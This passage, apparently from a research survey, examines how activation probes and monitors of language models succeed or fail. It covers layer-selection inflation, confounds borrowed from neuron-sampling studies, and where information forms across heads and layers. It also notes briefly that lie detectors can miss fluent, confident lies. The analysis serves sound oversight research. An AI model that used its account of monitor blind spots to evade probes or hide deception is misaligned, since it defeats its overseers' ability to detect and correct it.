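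In the smallest GPT-2 model, the controls reduced the raw correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, they removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%. So most of the signal that an error probe seems to detect in the activations is already available in the output.

The rest varied sharply among the Pythia models, a family trained on nearly the same data by nearly the same method. The last column of the table also controls for the loss that a small neural network predicts from the final layer.

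| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Correlation after removing confidence | After also removing the final-layer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed from data | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
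| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The correlation ended near 0.10 in all three models with 24 layers and 16 heads, and stayed between 0.21 and 0.38 in the others. In the low group, it was about equally weak at every layer, so choosing a different layer would not have helped. Small nonlinear probes reached at most 0.17. Each of these probes read only one layer, so a probe that combined layers might have done better.

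Early in training, the 1.4B model's partial correlation was 0.314. It fell to 0.113, recovered to 0.214 and ended at 0.106, even as the model became better at predicting text. The 1B model's partial correlation also fell, to 0.134, but recovered. Stopping the 1.4B model's training at a different point could have put it in the other group, so anyone who relies on such a probe should test it again whenever the model changes.

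The study's title overstates the role of architecture. The two lowest-scoring Pythia models both have 24 layers and 16 heads, and no other Pythia model has either, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Carmichael calculates a 1 in 28 chance that the two lowest of the eight model sizes would be this pair. But the 2.8B and 6.9B models also share a configuration, so the chance that the two lowest would share one is 2 in 28, or 7%. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, from different developers, have the same number of layers and heads and equally wide activations, yet they score 0.313 and 0.093, so training must also matter a great deal.

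A low score can also result from how the probe was trained. When tested on web text in Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on web text scored −0.029, while one trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191. The web-trained probe's score alone would have suggested that the model had no signal to detect. In the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, training the probe on more tokens raised the score from about 0.15 to 0.215.

The score also depends on the choice of controls. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 0.240 to 0.103 after controlling for how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible tokens, as well as for its top probability. The low-scoring Pythia models had scores close to 0.103 under the standard controls.

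Token loss is also a much narrower target than most overseers need. It measures how surprising the next token is, and a fluent lie may contain no surprising tokens. On confident false answers, the probes had AUROCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 in three models, close to chance.

The practical benefit was small even for ordinary errors. When the probe and the confidence measure each flagged 20% of tokens in GPT-2, the probe caught 14.9% of errors that confidence missed, while a random ranking would have caught 13.0%. On question-answering tasks, the probes caught between 10.9% and 13.4% in seven of nine tests. Carmichael didn't compare these results with random rankings on the same tasks.

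### The best of eighty layers

Each measured AUROC in these layer sweeps is the layer's true AUROC plus some error from the limited test sample. Picking the highest favours layers whose errors happened to be positive, so the selected layer's measured AUROC is too high on average.

Suppose all 80 layers have a true AUROC of 0.75, and the test set has 60 positive and 60 negative cases. The standard error of each layer's measured AUROC is then about 0.045. If the errors were independent across layers, the best layer would score about 0.86 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors, so the effective number of independent tries is smaller, but even with ten, the best score would average about 0.82. The sweep would also produce a "best layer" although all the layers are equally good.

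This matters most for small test sets and weak signals. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* used 120 test items. On these, random directions at the best layer had a mean AUROC of 0.476 and a standard deviation of 0.102. The best of 60 independent directions like these would score about 0.71. The probe scored 0.814, which is well above that but probably still somewhat inflated. The study also chose its classification threshold on the same 120 items, so its balanced accuracy of 77% is probably inflated too.

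Nguyen and colleagues chose their layers on the same benchmark they used to report AUROCs. With about 400 test prompts, this probably raised the AUROCs by a few hundredths at most, far too little to explain the gap between their main probe's 0.816 and a random control's 0.517. A stricter control would also use the best of the 80 layers for the random probe. They also tested the probes on other datasets, which is a better check on whether the result generalises.

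*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the inflation in models trained on electrical recordings from the brain. In 36 comparisons, choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. A middle layer's apparent advantage over the model's output disappeared in nine comparisons but remained in 11 others, so a sweep can still find a real peak.

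The inflation can also be small. When Carmichael retested the chosen layers on new text, the scores differed from the originals by 4.3% on average, and nine of the 12 models scored lower. The top few layers were almost equally good in most models, so choosing among them changed little. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible inflation in two models, but the search it describes is over the number of dimensions in the probe, so the result is less informative about choosing layers.

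The basic remedy is to train the probe on one set of data, choose the layer on a second and measure performance on a third. If there are too few examples for this, researchers can reuse them through nested cross-validation. They set aside a fifth of the data, train the probe and choose the layer using only the rest, and test the result on the fifth they set aside. They repeat this for each fifth, so that every example is used for testing but never helps choose the layer for its own test.

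Related examples have to stay together when the data is split. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone, keeping paired examples in the same fold. If one prompt of a matched pair were used for training and the other for testing, the probe could score higher because it had already seen nearly the same text.

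Repeating the test with new random seeds for the probe doesn't solve the problem, because the test cases and their peculiarities stay the same. Publishing the whole curve of performance by layer, with its uncertainty, also helps. Subhnil and colleagues found their highest AUROC at layer 23, but its confidence interval overlapped with those of most neighbouring layers. A small mistake in choosing the layer would therefore barely affect a monitor's performance. The overlap is also a reason not to read much into layer 23 having the highest score.

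A layer chosen on validation data kept separate from the test data can still be a poor choice if the validation data doesn't resemble the cases the monitor will face. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used the standard validation procedure to choose layers of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie detectors. This led to layers 4 and 5, and both detectors did poorly on most of the evaluations. Using role-play examples for validation instead moved the first detector to layer 22, which raised its best score from 0.645 to 0.862 but lowered its worst from 0.472 to 0.170.

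## Electrode sampling: what a small sample of neurons preserves and distorts

Researchers can read every layer of a language model before choosing one, but neuroscientists studying a living brain can record only a tiny fraction of its neurons. Their instruments partly determine which ones. Some conclusions from these samples hold for the whole circuit, while others remain wrong however long the recording runs.

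### Which neurons an instrument picks up

An electrode in brain tissue records the voltage spikes that nearby neurons produce when they fire. Software then sorts the spikes by shape and assigns each group to one neuron. This method cannot detect a neuron that never fires, and a neuron that fires rarely may produce too few spikes for the software to recognise. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, estimated how many neurons their probes missed in mouse visual cortex. If a probe detects spikes from up to 50 micrometres away, the probes' average yield implies a density of about 42,000 excitatory neurons per cubic millimetre, whereas the known density is about 90,000.

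The neurons that electrodes miss are probably mostly quiet ones. Nautilus reports that researchers who recorded from inside individual cells found most cortical neurons firing far less than the textbook rates of 10 to 100 spikes per second. Those rates describe only the most active 3 to 20% of cells. Some neuroscientists compare the rest to dark matter, because electrodes can hardly detect them. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2019), in *Silent Neurons*, was not convinced by the stronger claim that most neurons never fire. A neuron that is silent in one experiment may well respond to something the experiment didn't include. Low activity also doesn't make a neuron unimportant. NYU Langone describes rodent experiments suggesting that the cells least active during a task may matter most for doing it correctly.

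Calcium imaging has a different bias. It films a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium enters a firing neuron, so it can detect quiet neurons as well as active ones, but the brightness is a slow and distorted record of the spikes. In cells recorded with both methods, about 75% of the 100-millisecond intervals that contained spikes produced no detectable event in the film. A burst of four spikes can produce a signal ten times as large as four isolated spikes, although an electrode records four spikes in both cases.

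Siegle and colleagues compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 neurons recorded by electrodes, in mice that saw the same patterns, photographs and films. The two methods gave similar estimates of what neurons prefer, such as the speed of a moving pattern, but different estimates of how many neurons respond and how selective those neurons are. In the imaging data, only about 10% of neurons responded reliably to all four kinds of stimulus, and the largest group responded reliably to none. The same analysis of the electrode data put about 40% of neurons in the group that responded reliably to all four, and no neurons in the group that responded reliably to none.

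To find the cause, Siegle and colleagues converted the electrode recordings into simulated fluorescence. This reduced the gap in selectivity from 0.41 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions, but it didn't reduce the gap in responsiveness. To close the second gap, they had to discard the least active 61 to 93% of the imaged neurons or apply a very strict limit on electrode recordings that mixed spikes from several cells. Discarding quiet neurons also widened the gap in selectivity, so no single correction closed both gaps. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2020) also found that the two methods disagreed, in recordings from motor cortex. According to *Inferring spikes from calcium imaging in dopamine neurons*, the way calcium distorts spikes could explain those discrepancies.

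A moderate selection bias can change a conclusion. If 30% of neurons respond to a stimulus, and electrodes detect 80% of the responsive neurons but only 30% of the others, then 53% of the detected neurons respond (24 of every 45). Recording more neurons in the same way makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the bias.

### Two neurons with an unseen input

Even an unbiased sample can mislead when researchers ask how neurons affect each other. Let two unconnected neurons receive the same unseen signal c, each with its own independent noise:

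x = c + e₁ and y = c + e₂.

If c, e₁ and e₂ all have variance v, the shared part gives the two neurons a covariance of v, and each neuron has a total variance of 2v. Their correlation is therefore v/(2v) = 0.5, although neither affects the other. With 100 independent measurements, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.075. With a million, it is below 0.001, so a longer recording makes the false connection look more certain.

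Recording c would solve the problem. It correlates at 0.707 with each neuron, and the partial correlation that Carmichael used for error probes then comes out at zero, because 0.5 − 0.707 × 0.707 = 0. Recording other neurons that receive c helps less, since each adds noise of its own. With k such neurons as controls, the partial correlation is

1 / (k + 2).

One extra neuron lowers it from 0.5 to 0.33, and it takes eight to reach 0.1.

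*Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* (Soudry, Keshri and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated network of 50 neurons, 16 of which had no connections to one another but shared inputs from the other 34. Analyzing only those 16 produced many false connections, even with 500 million time steps of data.

### Connections that run through hidden neurons

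Hidden neurons can also distort a connection that does exist. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived an approximate formula for the effect. The measured connection from one neuron to another is the true connection plus a contribution from every path between them that runs only through hidden neurons. With one hidden neuron, h, and no feedback, the formula is

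measured(1→2) = w(1→2) + w(1→h) × g × w(h→2),

where w is the strength of a connection and g is how strongly the hidden neuron responds to its input. If neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with strength 1, excites h with strength 1, and h inhibits neuron 2 with strength 1.5, then for g = 0.5 the measured connection is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The direct signal arrives first, so neuron 2 is briefly more likely to fire and then less likely. Experiments on a real circuit of this type had shown the same sequence.

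Reversing the calculation can't identify a unique circuit. In one of Brinkman and colleagues' examples, the hidden neuron becomes less responsive after it fires. In another, it doesn't, but a second hidden neuron inhibits it. The measured connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 is nearly identical in the two circuits. Enough data might reveal the small difference, but the amount needed could be impractically large. A model can therefore fit the recording well and still have the wrong mechanism.

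How much hidden neurons matter in a large network depends on how connection strength changes with the number of inputs per neuron, n. In a densely connected network, there are roughly n two-step paths between any two neurons. If the paths' signs are random, their combined strength is about √n times that of a single path. When connections have strength 1/n, each two-step path has strength 1/n², and their combined strength is smaller than a direct connection by a factor of √n. When connections have strength 1/√n, each path has strength 1/n, and their combined strength is about 1/√n, as large as a direct connection.

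Brinkman and colleagues confirmed this in simulated networks of 1,000 neurons. Hidden neurons had almost no effect when connections were weak, but when connections were strong, the typical error reached about half the size of a typical true connection. This error depended on the fraction of neurons recorded, f, and not on their number. It was roughly proportional to √(1 − f), so recording half the network would remove only about a third of the error. Experiments on cultured neurons fit the strong-connection case better. However, the simulated networks were mostly random, and a real circuit with more structure could behave differently.

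### Distributions that researchers can correct

An electrode that records a neuron cleanly measures that neuron's firing rate correctly, whatever the unrecorded neurons do. Errors arise when researchers use a sample of neurons to describe a property of the whole group.

Neuronal avalanches are a well-studied example. An avalanche is a cascade of spikes, and its size is the number of spikes in it. Levina and Priesemann (2017), in *Subsampling scaling*, worked out what happens to the distribution of sizes when each spike has a probability p of being in the sample. If P(n) is the true share of avalanches with n spikes, the share that appear to have s spikes is

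P_sub(s) = the sum over n ≥ s of P(n) × C(n, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s spikes out of n. With p = 0.1, an avalanche of three spikes goes entirely unseen 72.9% of the time and appears to have one spike 24.3% of the time.

Sampling preserves the shape of some distributions, such as the exponential. If avalanche sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 50, the sizes seen in a 10% sample are too, with a mean of 5 if unseen avalanches are counted as zeros. Dividing by the sampled fraction, p, recovers the true mean. A power law, in which P(n) is proportional to n^(−γ), loses its shape at small sizes, because some avalanches that look small are large ones that the sample mostly missed. The same formula applies to the number of connections per neuron, since a random sample of neurons retains each connection of a recorded neuron with probability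 p.

For a power law that ends in a gradual cutoff, Levina and Priesemann derived an approximate correction:

P(s) ≈ p × P_sub(ps).

With a 10% sample of neurons, the true share of avalanches of size 1,000 is about a tenth of the observed share of avalanches of size 100. This correction works when the cutoff is gradual enough, as it typically is in a critical network, where each spike triggers one further spike on average. It fails in networks where activity dies out faster.

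This failure can be used to test whether a network is critical. Levina and Priesemann had recordings from 58 sites in cultures of about 50,000 rat neurons, and they created smaller samples by leaving out some of the sites. If the network is critical, the corrected curves from all sample sizes should coincide. The curves coincided in mature cultures but not in young ones, which suggests that the networks, including the neurons nobody recorded, approach a critical state as they develop.

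The correction assumes a random sample, but electrodes usually sit close together. *Learning more by sampling less* (Priesemann, Wibral and Triesch, 2013) found in simulations that avalanche measures such as size and duration were overestimated when sites were closely spaced and underestimated when they were widely spaced. The electrodes in the cultures formed a regular grid. Dropping some at random tests whether the results from the grid are consistent, but can't show that the grid represents the whole culture.

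### Averages over many similar neurons

Averages over a population can survive severe subsampling. One example is the similarity between a network's responses to two stimuli, a and b. If r_i(a) is neuron i's response to a, the similarity is

Φ(a, b) = [r_1(a)r_1(b) + … + r_N(a)r_N(b)] / N.

A random sample of M neurons estimates this average with an error that shrinks as 1/√M. If the products have a standard deviation of 2, then 400 neurons give a standard error of 0.1, whether the network has a hundred thousand neurons or a billion. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) calls this benign subsampling. In the theories it reviews, a few such averages are enough to predict how a network's performance changes as it learns, and researchers don't have to record the same neurons every day.

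These theories treat neurons as statistically interchangeable, but real neurons differ in type, and in many sensory areas neurons with similar responses sit close together. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave the consequences to future work. They also warn that small coordinated changes across many neurons affect similarities more than large changes in single neurons do, which limits how small a sample can be.

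A language model's components are often far from interchangeable. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads copy information about the rhyme to the newline token. A random tenth of the model's heads would miss all five about 59% of the time and include all five about once in 100,000 samples. Such a sample could estimate an average over heads quite well without revealing anything about how the rhyme information reaches the newline.

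### Does a larger sample reveal more dimensions?

Activity in hundreds of neurons often varies along only a few independent directions, or dimensions. Researchers commonly count the dimensions needed to explain a fixed share of the variance. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) argues that these counts may be low because the tasks are simple. When a monkey reaches in eight directions, neural activity changes smoothly with the direction and the time since the movement began. This allows only a limited number of distinct patterns, which Gao and Ganguli call the task complexity, and the data can't have more dimensions than that. Researchers can raise this limit by using a richer task, but not by recording more neurons.

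Their theory also explains how a small sample can be enough. If the few active dimensions are spread randomly over the neurons, almost every neuron carries a trace of each. The number of neurons needed to recover the overall pattern then grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity. For single trials, a rough condition is

SNR × √(MP) > K,

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of one neuron, M the number of recorded neurons, P the number of trials and K the number of dimensions. M and P must also each exceed K. With an SNR of 0.1 and 20 dimensions, MP has to exceed 40,000, so 100 neurons over 400 trials would be about enough. More trials can make up for fewer neurons in this case, unlike in the case of hidden common input, because the sample already contains the signal.

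*Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (Manley, Demas et al., 2024) reports a very different result from imaging a million neurons across the mouse cortex. Dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons and showed no limit. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour, while the additional dimensions had no immediate link to it. Alipasha Vaziri, whose laboratory developed the imaging technique, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier estimates may have been low because researchers could not record enough neurons.

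The results are compatible because Gao and Ganguli's limit applies to activity averaged over repeated trials. Averaging removes activity unrelated to the task, which could include most of the dimensions that Manley and colleagues found. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, observed something similar in rats. As the number of neurons increased, dimensionality grew faster between trials than during stimuli.

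The choice of measure matters too. If λ_i is the variance along direction i, the participation ratio is (the sum of λ_i)² divided by the sum of λ_i². For N neurons with equal variance and an average squared correlation of q between pairs, it equals

D = N / [1 + (N − 1)q].

With q = 0.01, D is about 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and almost 100 for a million. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* uses this measure to extrapolate from recordings and also finds that dimensionality grows more slowly than the number of neurons. A measure that gives more weight to low-variance directions could keep rising as neurons are added. Dimensionality is weak evidence of what a circuit computes, because *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) reports that random networks reproduce the observed values.

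For a monitor, it matters more how many neurons are needed to read one particular state. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo et al., 2025) concludes that a few thousand neurons may be enough to decode what a circuit represents at a given moment, but that predicting its activity over several seconds may take millions. In the paper's simplified model, the error in the estimated dynamics is proportional to T/√M, where T is the timescale of the process and M is the number of recorded neurons. A process 100 times slower therefore needs 10,000 times as many neurons for the same accuracy.

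### Recording every pair at some time

Soudry and colleagues propose "shotgun" sampling as a remedy for hidden common input without recording all neurons at once. The name comes from the method of sequencing a genome in overlapping fragments. The experimenter records one small group of neurons for a while, then another, until every pair has been recorded together for long enough.

Recording neurons in pairs is enough because the method uses only each neuron's average activity and the covariances between neurons, both at the same moment and one time step apart. In the unseen-signal example, one session could measure x with y, another x with c, and a third y with c. The three correlations of 0.5, 0.707 and 0.707 show that x and y have no direct link, even though no session recorded all three signals. In the simulated network of 50 neurons, spreading the observations over the whole network removed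 the false connections.

The method must choose which neurons to record without regard to their activity, so it can't record neurons only when they are active. The connections must stay the same throughout the experiment, and every pair of neurons must be recorded together often. Moving a microscope steadily across the tissue doesn't meet this last condition, because distant neurons never appear in the same view. Soudry and colleagues also assume a particular model of how neurons fire, although the method still worked reasonably well on simulated neurons of another kind.

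It also takes a lot of data. If each recording covers a random fraction p of the neurons, a given pair appears together in only p² of the recordings, or 1% when p = 0.1. The necessary recording time grows in proportion to

N / (p²m²),

where N is the number of neurons and m the average chance that a neuron fires in one time step. If all the neurons fired a tenth as often, the experiment would have to last 100 times as long, so quiet neurons remain a problem.

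Soudry and colleagues simulated 50 neurons and estimated the connections between them by recording just two neurons at a time for 5.5 hours. The estimates correlated at 0.84 with the true connections. In a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, their method detected 99.9% of excitatory connections of about median strength when it recorded every neuron, but 34.9% when it recorded a fifth of the neurons at a time and 16.1% when it recorded a tenth. They tested the method only in simulations and expect it to do worse on real data. Neurons that are never recorded can still cause errors.

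### A developer can record everything

Gao and Ganguli pointed out in 2015 that researchers can measure every neuron and connection in an artificial network, and know its entire training history. The same is true of a language model for anyone who has its weights. Software can record an activation of zero as easily as a large one, so it doesn't miss quiet units. Common inputs need not stay hidden either. Attention heads in the same layer take input from the same residual stream, so their outputs may well correlate, but a developer can record that stream and use patching to test whether one component affects another.

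Reading only part of the activations saves compute and storage, and the developer can measure how much accuracy this loses. The developer records the residual stream vectors at every layer and token for a sample of conversations, trains one probe on all of these vectors and another on the few that the monitor will read, and compares the two probes on new conversations. For Llama 3.3 70B, the full set of vectors for 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens would take up about 13 terabytes. Cunningham and colleagues made this kind of comparison between their all-layer probe and probes on fewer layers.

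Suppose the full probe catches 300 harmful conversations in the new sample. If the partial probe catches all of them too, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of the harmful conversations that the full probe would catch. If the partial probe misses 30, the developer can add layers or tokens until it catches them, then test the new design on fresh conversations. Siegle and colleagues could not make this comparison, because their electrodes and microscopes recorded different neurons in different mice, and neither method gave a complete record.

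Such a check can still miss failures that the two probes share, because both are trained on the same labels. Even a full recording of activations doesn't label which conversations are deceptive or harmful. With few examples, the full probe may also overfit and do worse than the partial one. The result applies only to conversations like those in the sample. A developer who keeps only the most active features to save storage would also reintroduce the electrode's bias against quiet units.

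## Computation spread over heads, layers and positions

Even with a full recording, a probe has to combine the activations in the right way. Suppose two token positions each hold an independent, fair random bit, and the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Given only one bit, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a probe that reads only one position can't predict the label better than chance, however flexible it is.

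A linear probe on both positions does no better. It scores each case as ua + vb, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Cases with differing bits score u or v, and cases with matching bits score 0 or u + v. The AUROC depends on four equally likely comparisons:

- u beats 0 if u is positive;
- u beats u + v if v is negative;
- v beats 0 if v is positive;
- v beats u + v if u is negative.

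Suppose the label is the XOR of two bits, a and b, and all four combinations are equally likely. A linear probe that receives only a and b has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever its weights, because it scores the positive input higher in exactly half of the four positive-negative pairs, with ties counted as half. If the probe also receives the product ab, it can compute a + b − 2ab, which equals the label, so the AUROC rises to 1. Inside a transformer, an MLP block can compute the product once an attention head has copied a to the position of b.

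When a model splits information across heads, layers or positions, a monitor needs all the parts and a probe that can combine them. When a model copies information to several places, a monitor needs only one copy, but removing that copy may not change the model's behaviour. When a model computes a result in steps, a monitor must read a layer and position where the result is already present.

### A change at one token, reported at another

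Zou, Sun and colleagues traced such steps in three models in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). Each prompt listed ten words with labels, such as the digits 0 to 9. In some runs, the researchers injected a concept at one of the words by adding a vector to the residual stream in one of the first four layers. The vector was three to six times as long as the original activation. The text stayed the same, and the model had to answer with the label of the word whose activation was altered, or "none" if it detected no change.

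The models named the right word in 44% to 66% of injected runs, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. Random directions of the same length gave at most 7%, so the size of the change can't explain the result. But Zou and colleagues had searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts that worked best. In one test of Qwen3-4B, the model located good concepts 48% of the time and a sample of poor ones 1.7% of the time, although even the poor ones had passed an initial screening. The experiment therefore explains how reports arise when they do, but gives little reason to think that models usually detect changes to their activations.

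To find the layer at which information about the injected position reaches the last token of the prompt, they grouped that token's activations without using the labels, then checked how well the groups matched the injected positions. The match improved sharply at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 29 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B, though it was already better than chance one layer earlier. Because this method picks up the largest differences between activations, a trained probe might read the position somewhat earlier.

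Zou and colleagues then replaced each attention head's output at the last token with its value from a run without an injection. For most heads, this barely changed accuracy. The largest drops came from one or two heads, which they call router heads, in the layer where the position became readable. To test what these heads do, they injected a concept at one word and forced the router heads to attend to the token just after a different word. The model then most often named that different word.

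Whether the model reports any position depends on a larger group of heads in earlier layers. Zou and colleagues searched for the 32 heads (about 3% to 4% of each model's heads) with the largest joint effect and called them gate heads. The table shows the results of replacing these groups' outputs.

| Outcome | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" after an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
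| The same, with gate heads set to their no-injection values | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| The same, with router heads also supplied from an injected run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Some position reported without an injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, with gate heads supplied from an injected run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Word chosen by redirecting the router heads | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |

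The third row shows that supplying the position is not enough to make the models report it. With the gate heads reset, the models mostly answered "none" even though the router heads carried a position. When the two groups of heads received outputs from injections at different words, the models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of runs and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. The separation is incomplete because the router heads also have some effect on whether the model reports a position.

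The gate heads' influence is spread over many of them. The selected heads clearly outperformed random heads from the same layers only in groups of more than 16. Zou and colleagues searched separately for the 32 heads that best suppress reports and the 32 that best produce them, and 16 to 18 heads appeared in both sets. That is more than the five to eight expected by chance, but neither search found a definitive set.

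A monitor of the residual stream in Qwen3-4B could detect the injection at the altered word from layer 3. At the last token, layers 17 to 23 increasingly show whether the model will report a position, but which position it will report becomes clear only at layer 24. In Llama 3.1 8B, the groups for different positions partly merge again by the last layer, so a monitor at that layer could miss information that was clear at layer 17.

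A monitor that reads only the router heads could predict which position the model will name. Zou and colleagues showed this pattern only in runs the model answered correctly, so it may not hold when the model fails to report an injection. They suggest monitoring the gate heads to check whether a model has detected a change, but reading only a few of them might not be enough.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a different arrangement in Gemma 3 27B when the model was asked to say whether it detected an "injected thought" and to name it. No single attention head mattered, and removing a whole attention layer had little effect. Resetting the MLP block at layer 45 of 62 lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers each carried weak evidence of the injection, and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. These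 early features converged on a much smaller set that promotes the answer "No". Resetting up to 200 features in that smaller set lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. A monitor of a few early features would therefore miss most of the evidence, but a monitor of the smaller set could do much better.

The tasks probably explain part of the difference. Zou and colleagues' models had to move information from one of ten words to the last token, which only attention can do. The earlier study also removed attention layers one at a time, so it could have missed a group of heads spread over several layers.

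### The performer of "Imagine"

Factual recall is an earlier example of a result that forms at one position and takes effect at another. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave six models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer "Yoko Ono", a model can first identify John Lennon, an intermediate answer that the prompt never names and that the researchers call the bridge. They removed prompts that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since those need no bridge.

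An activation can be read by inserting it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what it represents. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, this method recovered the bridge entity at the end of the song title in 49% of correctly answered cases, first at layer 7.7 on average. It recovered the final answer at the last token in 71% of cases, first at layer 16.9 on average. A monitor reading layer 8 at the last token would usually find neither name. Several methods, including blocking attention between the two tokens, detected information passing from one to the other in 78% to 97% of correctly answered cases across the models.

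This order suggests why models sometimes fail even when they answer correctly about each fact separately. If the bridge forms too late, few layers remain for the second step. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying an activation from a later layer back to an earlier one and running the model from there. For 32% to 66% of failed prompts, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The highest rate came from Pythia 6.9B, whose 32 layers allow 496 pairs. If each pair independently had a 0.2% chance of success, 63% of failures would be fixed by chance. Neighbouring pairs behave alike, which lowers that figure, but the success rates still overstate how often a lack of layers caused the failure.

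*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested the timing more directly by inserting the correct bridge at one layer at a time. Inserting it at layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, or layers 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6% to 20–26%, while inserting it in late layers failed. The paper also found that a model fine-tuned on a new fact can state it correctly yet still use the old one as the bridge. A monitor that checks only such a model's answers about the fact would not reveal which version the model uses in a longer chain of reasoning.

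*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this order for two-step questions but not for longer ones. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers pick out the answer, so the final answer may start as a guess by association. A monitor that can read the answer therefore can't assume that the model has completed every earlier step.

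### When removing a component changes little

Researchers often judge a component's importance by removing it and measuring the change in the output. This method underestimates importance when other components compensate for the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which named this problem, reported that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout.

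The best-studied case is GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed these heads, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of a known group of backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Without this rise, the preference would have fallen to about 1.2, if contributions add up. Someone who looked only at the effect of removing the copying heads would wrongly conclude that they hardly mattered.

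It is tempting to picture the backup heads as switching on when the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They varied the signal from a main component by degrees, with λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. They then measured the contribution E of a later component to the model's true-or-false verdict, and found that it followed a straight line:

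E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the support that the later component gives regardless of the main one. If γ is negative, the later component works against the main one, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Suppose own = 1 and γ = −1. The component contributes 1 − 1 = 0 in normal operation and 1 when the main signal is gone. It is active and follows the same rule in both cases, although it appears to switch on only when the main signal is gone. Its contribution in normal operation is zero because two influences cancel.

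In four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values well. This is good evidence against a switch, which would produce a flat line followed by a jump. However, the evidence comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs directly promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ in other tasks and components.

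A true duplicate can also hide a component's importance, as with the two copies of the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B. A duplicate helps a monitor, which can read either copy.

### Residual stream, heads, MLP blocks or stored keys

A monitor can read the outputs of attention heads or MLP blocks before they join the residual stream. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* compared these options for probes that detect requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. The table shows the best option and how many points higher it scored than the residual stream on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates.

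| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attention, +1.5 | MLP, +3.6 | Attention, +2.4 |
| Chemistry | MLP, +12 | MLP, +6.6 | MLP, +10.9 |

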